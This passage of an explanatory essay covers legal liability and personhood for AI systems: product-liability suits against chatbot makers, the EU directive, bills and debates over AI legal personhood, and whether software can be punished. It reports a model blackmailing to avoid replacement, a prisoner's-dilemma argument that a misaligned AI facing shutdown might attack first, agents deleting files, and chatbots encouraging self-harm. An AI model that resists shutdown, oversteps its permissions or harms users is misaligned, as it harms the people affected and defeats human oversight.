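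The bill's author, Maggy Krell, said it would ensure accountability when AI causes harm. In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), a statement from her office, she mentioned cases in which AI had "coaxed children into self-harm or even suicide". The law firm Baker Botts connects the law to a 1979 IBM maxim that computers can't be held accountable and so shouldn't make management decisions. California allows computers to make decisions but holds the people behind them accountable for the results.

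The statute doesn't make anybody liable, so the claimant still has to prove negligence, a defect or some other wrong. Defendants can still bring evidence about causation and foreseeability, and can argue that somebody else was at fault. In the bookkeeping case, the developer couldn't argue that the agent caused the harm on its own, but it could argue that the firm should have kept a backup.

A defendant could also argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do, which is close to Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap. I expect defendants will now put the autonomy defence in those terms. Whether it succeeds will depend largely on whether courts ask if the particular deletion was foreseeable or, as Himmelreich would, if the general risk was. A developer can foresee that a coding agent with permission to delete files will sometimes delete the wrong ones, so the defence won't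 often succeed if courts ask about the general risk.

### Is a chatbot a product?

Early court rulings are still the main guide to whether American product liability law applies to chatbots. The best known came in a case about Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to characters on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots imitate fictional people. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its founders and Google. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the app was a service and not a product.

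American courts don't generally treat ideas, words or images as products. One court refused to treat a video game as a product when a mother alleged that it had inspired her son's killer. But in 2022, a Florida court treated the ride-hailing company Lyft's app as a product, because the claimant alleged that the app had distracted the driver who hit them, and the claim didn't concern any ideas in the app.

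In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida applied the same distinction. It held that Character.AI was a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about ideas or expressions within it. Garcia's complaints about sexual conversations and remarks about suicide concerned content. She also complained that the app didn't check users' ages, that users couldn't exclude indecent material, and that the developers had programmed the characters to imitate human mannerisms. The court regarded these as design choices that had made the harmful conversations possible. It also held that she had adequately alleged a duty of care, because the defendants had released something with a foreseeable risk they could control.

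The company also argued in its defence that its users had a constitutional right to receive the chatbot's speech. The court wasn't prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. It added in a footnote that a chatbot is not a "person" and so isn't protected by the Bill of Rights. The footnote concerns only constitutional rights, so it doesn't settle who is liable for harm.

The court was deciding only whether the case could go ahead, so it assumed that Garcia's allegations were true. The parties settled in January 2026, before a jury could decide whether the app was defective.

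The line between design and content is harder to draw for a chatbot than for a social network. On a social network, users write the posts and the company designs the feed, but a chatbot's words come from a model the company trained. If an assistant tends to agree with a user who is planning to hurt himself, one could accurately call that tendency a design defect or call each reply an expression. An agent that deletes files may be an easier case, since a delete command doesn't express an idea.

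Even so, a ruling about social media has encouraged claimants. According to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*, a California judge refused in June 2026 to overturn a jury verdict against Meta and YouTube for harm to a child. The judge found substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed the child regardless of the content. Meta said it expected to win on appeal.

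OpenAI faces the largest group of similar claims, and no court has made a final ruling in any of them on whether ChatGPT is a product. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that a San Francisco court is handling twelve of them together. The motion to join the cases described eight, five of them over deaths, including those of a 16-year-old and a 17-year-old. Three other suits concern a mass shooting at Florida State University in 2025. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss these three, arguing that ChatGPT can't be considered a product, "much less a defective one". The claimants amended their complaints, and OpenAI asked again for dismissal in November, according to *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton,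 2026).

State governments are also suing AI companies. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally in June 2026. National Law Review's *Florida Just Pulled the Pin on AI Liability* (2026) lists negligence, strict liability and public nuisance among the claims, and warns that businesses building on another company's model might also be liable. In October, eight more attorneys general sued OpenAI in their own state courts. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) describes their allegation that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children at risk. Courts may still reject the claims in any of these lawsuits.

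Winning such a case doesn't guarantee payment. Character.AI's owner filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) lists the lawsuits from families among its troubles. The company had been losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*, and hopes to settle all the legal claims against it through the bankruptcy. A small developer may be unable to pay a large award, so insurance could matter to claimants as much as the rules on fault do.

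### Bills that would remove the need to prove a defect

New Jersey may settle the product question by statute. Assembly Bill A5607, introduced on 5 October 2026, would make every chatbot a product under product liability law. It would also give providers a "duty to ensure" that using their chatbot doesn't injure a user, and make them liable for any such injury even if they had taken all reasonable care. Giella (2026) reports in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* that one committee passed the bill by five votes to one, with one member not voting either way, and that it went to another committee on 19 October. Both houses and the governor would still have to approve it before it became law.

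New Jersey already has strict liability for products, but claimants must prove a defect, and a maker can defend its design by showing that no practical alternative existed. National Law Review's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products* points out that the bill, A5607, doesn't make clear whether either rule would survive. If neither did, claimants would no longer have to explain what was wrong inside the model, which would mostly remove the problem of opacity. They would still have to prove that using the chatbot caused the injury, which is often the hardest part of a case about a suicide.

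This is a strong argument for the bill, but the bill's wording seems to go too far. Read literally, it might make a provider pay a user who burns her hand while following a good recipe. Making providers liable only if the chatbot was less safe than people could reasonably expect would exclude such cases, but it would also bring back some of the difficulty of proof.

The bill might not help the bakery, because it covers injuries to "a user", and the user of the coding agent was the bookkeeping firm. Lost business records also might not count as an injury. The bill would, however, apply to any business that makes a chatbot available, so an airline in Air Canada's position could be liable even if it had not been careless, provided the passenger's lost money counted as an injury.

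A5607 follows a model bill from campaign groups including EPIC, a privacy organisation in Washington. That model, the *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026), would also require companies to tell users explicitly and regularly that chatbots aren't people. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB5044* (2026) would impose almost the same duty, but it went back to the House's Rules Committee in March 2026. Another Illinois bill, *SB3368* (2026), is closer to Moffatt because it would stop businesses that use chatbots in place of human representatives from disclaiming liability for materially misleading answers that cause a loss.

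Two U.S. senators from different parties introduced the AI LEAD Act in 2025. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish path for AI harm lawsuits* explains that the bill would class AI systems as products nationwide and let people sue developers over defective designs and missing warnings. Deployers could be liable if they substantially modified a system or deliberately misused it. After the break-ins by AI agents in 2026, several senators called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

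### Laws declaring that AI is not a person

A few states have passed laws that deny AI systems legal personhood. In 2022, Idaho barred the granting of personhood in the state to environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects. North Dakota excluded the same sorts of things from its legal definition of a person in 2023. A 2024 Utah law forbids government bodies, including courts, from granting or recognising personhood for AI, bodies of water, land, plants, animals, the weather and objects in space.

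These lists suggest that accountability for AI was not the legislators' main concern. Campaigners had been seeking legal rights for rivers and other natural features, and some in Utah wanted them for the Great Salt Lake. Legislators seem to have added AI as another thing they didn't want judges to recognize as a legal person.

Newer proposals are more directly about AI. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025, House Bill 469, would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from owning property, marrying or serving as company officers. It would also make owners, developers or users responsible for the harm the systems cause, and its sponsor presents it as a way to keep humans accountable. A Kentucky bill denying AI personhood is planned for 2027. Neither proposal is in force, unlike the laws in Idaho, North Dakota and Utah.

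The enacted bans on AI personhood change very little for someone in the bakery's position, who couldn't have sued the coding agent before them either. The bans don't settle who has to pay, so a careful firm in Idaho can still argue that nobody does. AB 316 doesn't mention personhood, but it is more useful to a claimant because it stops a defendant who can be sued from using one argument. The bans would matter more if courts were otherwise likely to recognise an AI system as a person.

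### Europe's new product rules

The European Union has gone further than any American state in adapting product liability to software. Its revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) replaces one from 1985 and expressly covers software, including AI systems, whether it comes on a device or over the internet. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

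Claimants must still prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but the directive makes this easier in several ways. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the company fails to disclose that evidence;
- the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm; or
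- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use.

In technically complicated cases, the court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but proving it would be excessively difficult despite the disclosure. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. A claimant who can't explain why a model did something may therefore still win, although showing that a defect is "likely" could require an expert.

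The directive also covers cases like Matthias's lift. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning after the company sells it. The recitals, which explain the directive's purpose, state that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. This doesn't contradict Matthias, because the directive makes the manufacturer pay without finding it to blame.

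Suppose a family uses a coding agent to tidy its computer, and the agent deletes a folder it had been told to keep, which held ten years of photographs. The directive covers the destruction of data, so the family could claim the cost of restoring the photographs. They could argue that the deletion was an obvious malfunction. The bakery can't use the directive, because only people can claim under it, not companies. Even if the owner runs the bakery in her own name, the directive excludes data used for professional purposes.

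A directive sets out what each country's law must achieve, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write this one into national law. Germany's justice ministry published a draft in September 2025 that would extend product liability law to software. If a state misses the deadline, people there generally won't be able to enforce the directive directly against a private company. The new rules apply only to products placed on the market after that date, so harm from an older version of an assistant would mostly come under the 1985 rules, which were written with physical goods in mind.

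The EU had planned a second measure that might have helped the bakery. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, covered fault-based claims, including those brought by businesses. A claimant would still have had to show that the company broke a duty of care, but in some cases the court would then have presumed that this fault led to the AI system's harmful output. The figures of 5, 3 and 2 in 10,000 showed how difficult that link is to prove. Courts could also have ordered disclosure for systems that EU law classes as high-risk. A bookkeeping agent probably wouldn't have been in that class, and for other systems the presumption would have applied only if the court thought the link was excessively difficult to prove.

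The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it has since done so. A bakery in the EU therefore has to rely on its contract and its own country's negligence law, and in most cases it would have to prove that somebody's carelessness led to the deletion.

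## Should the law make AI systems persons that can be sued or punished?

If the bakery could sue the coding agent itself, it might not have to prove that anyone at the firm or the developer had been careless. The agent would need legal personhood to be sued. It would also need some money, or the bakery would gain nothing by winning.

Legal personhood is a bundle of rights and duties, and not every person holds the same bundle. An adult can vote, marry, sign contracts and go to prison. A child is also a person, but often can't make a binding contract. A company can own property, sue and be sued, but can't vote or marry. *Legal Personhood for Models* compares these bundles to partly overlapping circles, so that no holder is more of a person than another. According to *Examining Batenka's Legal Personhood Framework for Models*, the law professor Nadia Batenka thinks AI systems should likewise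 acquire particular rights and duties over time, without any "on-off binary switch". But some judges see personhood as all or nothing. In 2015, a New York judge deciding a case about two research chimpanzees described it that way, at least for rights. A legislature could avoid an all-or-nothing reading by listing exactly what a new kind of person may do and what it owes.

Lawyers also distinguish natural persons, who are human beings and have rights for their own sake, from juristic persons such as companies, which have rights because the arrangement is useful. Hoel and Aguirre (2026) note in *The Rights Monster* that tradition credits the second idea to Pope Innocent IV, who wrote in about 1250 that a monastery could hold certain rights although it had no soul. The agent only has to be a juristic person for the bakery to sue it, so the bakery doesn't have to show that the agent is conscious.

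### From an artificial trustee to a company without people

In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992), the American legal scholar Lawrence Solum asked whether an AI system could serve as a trustee, who manages property for someone else's benefit. A trustee who breaks the rules has to compensate the beneficiaries, which an AI system may be unable to do because it may own nothing. Solum thought insurance could solve much of this problem. He also considered whether an AI system could claim constitutional rights, and doubted that anyone could settle that question before people had lived with such systems.

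In May 2016, a committee of the European Parliament proposed a legal status for the most sophisticated robots. In February 2017, the full Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making them "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". That May, the European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body, objected that having to pay for harm gives manufacturers an incentive to prevent it, which they would lose if liability passed to the robot. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea in 2018. The Commission never proposed such a status, and in 2020 the Parliament itself resolved that AI systems didn't need legal personality.

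The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued that American company law already offers a way round. His route uses a limited liability company (LLC), whose owners, called members, normally lose no more than they put in:

1. A person sets up an LLC with herself as the only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the company must do whatever a particular program decides.
3. She leaves, and the company carries on without any members.

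Bayern also described two LLCs that own each other, so that each has a member, in case the law dissolves a company with none. Another scholar, Matthew Scherer, doubted that the memberless version would work but agreed that software could effectively control an LLC. *Human Indignity* (2018) points out that loopholes like this might make personhood available without a new law or court ruling. Strictly, the company would be the person and the software would only run it, so state laws that deny personhood to AI may not block this route.

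Some governments are now openly considering such companies. In June 2026, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, announced a plan for a "non-human corporation" that AI agents would own and run. It could have human shareholders but wouldn't need them. According to Mint, it would pay low taxes and set its own governance rules. Hoel and Aguirre report that Delaware, where many American companies register, is exploring something similar to an LLC with an AI agent in charge.

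Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) describes the debate over Milei's plan. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that no human would be left to hold accountable, and that prison, the ultimate deterrent for a human executive, would not deter a machine. Milei replied that personhood would make AI agents easier to govern, because the authorities could fine them, disable them, seize their assets or dissolve them. The columnist, Steven Boykey Sidley, dislikes Milei's deregulation but partly agrees with him on this point. He writes that if an agent with no legal identity drains your bank account, there is no one to summon or fine.

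Usually, though, there is someone to hold responsible, namely whoever deployed the agent. The hard cases are those in which that person hides, as the operator of the agent MJ Rathbun did. Requiring every agent to have a registered human behind it would have helped Scott Shambaugh more than the right to sue an agent that owned nothing.

### Rights as part of a bargain

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, make a different case for personhood. They worry about a powerful future AI system whose goals differ from its developer's. In AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), a podcast interview, Salib explains that if such a system is simply property, the developer has a strong reason to switch it off or retrain it, since a system that does what the developer wants 80% of the time is worth more than one that does so 70% of the time. Either outcome would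 leave the system achieving almost none of its goals, so it has a reason to attack first.

*Beyond Control*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises this as a prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs below are invented, with the developer's first in each pair:

| | AI system keeps the peace | AI system attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Developer shuts it down or retrains it | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

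Whatever the AI system does, the developer gets a higher payoff by acting against it (5 instead of 3 if the system cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if it doesn't). The system also gets a higher payoff by acting against the developer, so each ends up with 1 when both could have had 3 by cooperating.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving such systems rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. The two sides could then trade, and an attacker would lose all future trade. Suppose trade raises the value of peace to 6 for each side. Attacking a peaceful partner still yields only 5, so neither side gains by attacking first. But if each expects the other to attack, attacking is still better (1 instead of 0). The rights therefore give each side a reason to keep the peace but little assurance that the other will.

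The argument also depends on the system having lasting aims of its own and on people's work staying valuable to it. A system might spend what it earned on preparing a better attack. Even so, the proposal would help make AI systems accountable, because a system that owns things it needs for its aims could lose them in court.

Arbel, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose a type of company called an A-corp, which humans would own and AI systems would run. Someone who was harmed could sue a named company with an identifiable human owner, without having to decide whether the weights, the conversation or the product was responsible. The company would also own the computing power and money that its AI systems use. Arbel and colleagues expect those systems to share control only with others that have the same goals, so that over time an A-corp would become a stable entity that responds rationally to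 the threat of liability. Nobody has yet tested this prediction about incentives.

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo and colleagues (2025) regard personhood as a set of obligations that societies confer to solve practical problems, and argue that societies can confer some of them without the rest. A society could let an AI agent sign contracts and make it subject to sanctions without deciding whether it is conscious or giving it a vote. Their argument doesn't depend on AI systems becoming dangerous. Claudio Novelli also defends a limited status on functional grounds, mainly to distribute liability better when a system does harm that nobody could predict. Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, adds that we may never be certain whether a system is conscious, and recommends limited personhood as a precaution.

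Ships show how such a partial status can work. Under American maritime law, someone with a claim for damage can sue the ship itself and have a court seize it, even if the owner is abroad. Nobody thinks the ship is to blame, but the arrangement works because the ship is valuable and can't be copied. Seizing one copy of a coding agent would bring the bakery almost nothing, and the developer could start another copy within seconds. This kind of status would help a claimant only if the agent held assets worth seizing.

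### The "rights monster"

Hoel, a neuroscientist, and Aguirre, the president of the non-profit Future of Life Institute, think giving AI systems any form of legal personhood would be a mistake. They first argue that AI systems don't qualify as natural persons, which they take to be conscious subjects who last over time and for whom things can go well or badly. They think current systems are unlikely to be conscious, given their architecture. They argue that even a conscious system wouldn't qualify, because its consciousness wouldn't belong to one lasting self, and they think the swarms of agents now in use make this problem worse.

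Most of the proposals above concern the remaining kind, juristic personhood, and the objection to it is about where it would lead. Hoel (2026) says in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"* that rights exist to give their holders freedom from control, so giving them to AI systems means losing control of those systems. AI systems are easier than companies to see as human, and they can argue for more rights themselves. If they got the vote, they could make enough copies of themselves to outvote everyone else.

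The example about voting is less worrying than it sounds. No sensible electoral law gives companies a vote in national elections, because anyone can set up a hundred companies in an afternoon. A duty to pay damages also brings little freedom. Hoel's point about machine-run companies is harder to answer. American companies have acquired many rights over the centuries, including the right to spend money to influence elections. An AI system in charge of a company could use all of these rights from the first day, even if no legislator had decided that it should.

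Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, dispute the claim about losing control. They assume for the sake of argument that some future system is a natural person with a right to go on existing, and ask what American law would allow. Courts already balance one person's rights against other people's safety. Alexander and Simon conclude that the law could require an off-switch that suspends a dangerous system while storing its weights and current state, as long as someone reviews the decision. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify. If they are right, even full personhood would allow emergency measures. But a right to review would cause delays and disputes in cases that a developer now settles on its own, and suspending a system achieves little if it has already copied itself elsewhere.

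Other critics are more concerned about the companies than the machines. *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* (Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale, 2024) argues that rights for robots would resemble corporate rights and might protect the AI industry from accountability. *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Stanger and Schneier, 2026) describes how Elon Musk's xAI has already treated its chatbot, Grok, as both the company's own expression and something separate from it. xAI told a Colorado court in 2026 that every choice in building Grok is an expressive act and that Grok's output is protected speech. But when Grok praised Hitler in 2025, xAI blamed a code update that it said was independent of the model, and the apology appeared under Grok's name. If Grok had been a legal person, xAI might also have tried to make it liable for any damages.

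Hoel and Aguirre recommend that natural persons keep control of AI systems, that owners register the systems, and that courts be able to read how the systems reached their decisions. They also want developers to use "qualiaphobic" designs, which would have as little capacity for consciousness as possible, so that nobody wrongs an AI system by denying it rights. The first three measures would help the bakery and don't require agreement about consciousness.

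### An entity with too little to lose

Even if personhood led to no further rights, an AI person might have too little money for the threat of liability to make it careful. Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI entity does a job with a 10% chance of causing a loss of 1,000,000. A precaution costing 30,000 would reduce the chance to 5%, saving society 50,000 on average, so it is worth taking.

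But the entity can't lose more than it has. If it has assets of 100,000 and must pay for any harm it causes, its expected bill is 10,000 without the precaution and 5,000 with it. The precaution would cost 30,000 and save the entity 5,000, so the entity skips it.

| Entity's assets | Expected bill without precaution | Expected bill with precaution | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
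| 600,000 | 60,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |

The precaution pays for itself only if the entity has at least 600,000 in assets. If the entity buys the precaution out of those assets, it has slightly less left to lose, and the threshold falls to 570,000. The table assumes strict liability. Under a negligence rule, an entity that took the precaution would owe nothing, so the precaution would save it the whole expected bill and the threshold would be 300,000. An entity with 100,000 would still skip the precaution.

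Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and it affects small human companies too. But a human director may also worry about her reputation or licence, and may care about the people she could hurt. The case for limiting liability is also weaker for AI entities. The Future of Life Institute explains that when investors could lose everything they owned, they put money only into companies they could closely control, so it was hard to raise enough for large projects. Personhood and limited liability solved that problem, but an AI agent that costs almost nothing to set up doesn't need to raise money from thousands of investors.

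Solum's answer, insurance, can work if the insurer knows what the entity is doing. Suppose full cover for a job would cost about 100,000 without a precaution and 50,000 with it, ignoring the insurer's costs and profit. The entity would then spend 30,000 on the precaution to save 50,000 on insurance. If the insurer can't tell whether the entity has taken the precaution, it has to charge the same price either way, which removes that incentive. With an opaque model, the insurer may often be unable to tell.

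### Many small entities and one shared defect

A legislature could instead require each entity to hold a minimum amount of capital. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank argues that this works badly for AI. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), he treats personhood as a grant of limited liability and asks when it leaves people with enough reason to be careful.

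His first worry is that AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can divide its business among many of them, each with little money. Taxi owners have done this with companies. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, a 1966 New York case, a man was hit by a cab whose owner was a company with two cabs and the minimum insurance the law required. The man said that Carlton, a shareholder in that company, had nine others like it. The state's highest court held that the complaint gave no ground for making Carlton pay personally, but let the man amend it. Carlton had to buy cabs and register ten companies, which costs more than creating AI entities. Zucca calculates that AI entities would keep most of the liability shield even if each carried out only a few units of activity.

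He also argues that pooling the risk won't help if the entities all run on the same model, because one defect can make them fail together. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 1,000 entities each have a 0.4% chance of causing a loss in a given year. If they fail independently, an insurer can expect about four claims a year, and money for ten will be enough in more than 99.5% of years. If the whole risk instead comes from one shared defect, there are no claims in 99.6% of years and 1,000 in the rest. The average is still four a year, but in a year with 1,000 claims, money for ten would leave 990 victims unpaid.

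Insurance regulators often require enough capital to survive 99.5% of years. In the second case, an insurer could meet that standard with no capital, because claims arise in fewer than 0.5% of years. Zucca's third point is that a rule that looks strict may give nobody a reason to prevent a rare failure that hits everyone.

The developer is best placed to prevent that failure, but on Zucca's account it now bears only a small fraction of the harm caused by defects in its models. He compares it to a bank that sells the loans it makes. Regulators require such banks to keep at least 5% of the risk so that they have some reason to make good loans. Zucca calculates that an AI developer would need to bear nearly all of the loss that deployers can't pay, and the full harm from its defects if nobody can observe its safety work. He would accept limited liability for AI entities if courts added together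 the liability of entities under common control, if developers were liable for defects in their models and held capital to pay, and if regulators judged capital rules by the incentives they create as well as by whether firms stay solvent.

These results come from an economic model, and full liability might also keep useful products off the market. Under the model's conditions, the owner's entities count as one and the developer pays for defects, so most of the money comes from the parties a claimant would want to sue today. The AI person would still be a convenient name to put on the claim, and it could hold funds for small losses, but the bakery could get the same benefit from a compulsory insurance policy in the firm's name.

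### Could a court punish software?

The Israeli legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy set out three models in 2010 for deciding who is guilty when an AI system does something that would be a crime if a person did it:

- The system is a tool. If an employee uses the coding agent to destroy evidence of his own theft, he is guilty, just as if he had sent a small child to steal for him.
- The crime was a natural and probable result of what a person did. A programmer or user who should have foreseen it may be guilty of an offence of negligence, where the law has one. If he was already using the system for one crime, he may also be guilty of a further crime it committed along the way.
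- The system is guilty itself. Hallevy thought this was possible if it carried out the forbidden act and had the required mental state, such as knowledge, which he defined in terms that a machine could meet.

The first two do not require the law to treat an AI system as a person, and would cover most cases a prosecutor is likely to see. For the third, Hallevy adapted the usual sentences. Deletion would replace the death penalty, being switched off for a period would replace prison, and a system with no money could work off its fine.

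In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch examined the third model for cases where an AI system does serious harm and no person has committed a matching crime. They thought a conviction might show victims that what happened to them was wrong, and might make developers and owners more careful. They also thought lawyers could work around the lack of a guilty mind, as they have with companies. But they decided the drawbacks were too great, and preferred modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, together with civil liability.

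Their conclusion seems right for current systems, and it becomes clearer when one asks what each purpose of punishment would mean for software.

Deterrence works on someone who can foresee a penalty, minds it, and can change course to avoid it. We threaten people partly because we can't change their motives directly, but a developer can retrain a model, so threatening the model adds little and may even do harm. In Anthropic's invented scenario about an executive's affair, the model sometimes resorted to blackmail when it was about to be replaced, which is a reason not to rely on the fear of deletion to keep AI systems honest. To deter the developer, a court could order the deletion of a model that was very expensive to train, but a fine would be more precise because deletion would also take the model away from thousands of customers who had done nothing wrong.

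Desert raises the older question of whether the system is blameworthy at all, and copying makes it harder to decide which system to punish. Suppose the firm makes 100 copies of the agent the night after the deletion, each with the same weights and the same record of what happened. Punishing all of them seems excessive for one act, but picking one would be arbitrary. Schwitzgebel, in *Strange Intelligence*, discusses imaginary AI persons that can divide and merge at will. If a guilty one merged with an innocent one, a court could not punish the guilty one alone. Retraining raises a similar problem. A reformed prisoner is still the person who committed the crime and can remember doing it, but a retrained model may have neither the disposition that led to the act nor any record of it, and it's hard to see what punishing it would then be for.

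Incapacitation, which means preventing the offender from reoffending, makes the most sense. The firm can remove the agent's permissions, and a regulator could order the developer to withdraw a dangerous version everywhere. Software is in some ways easier to stop than a person because it doesn't have to be held in a prison. But a developer that has published a model's weights can't recall the copies on other people's computers, and convicting the model wouldn't change that. Where withdrawal is possible, a regulator needs evidence that the model is dangerous but doesn't have to prove it guilty.
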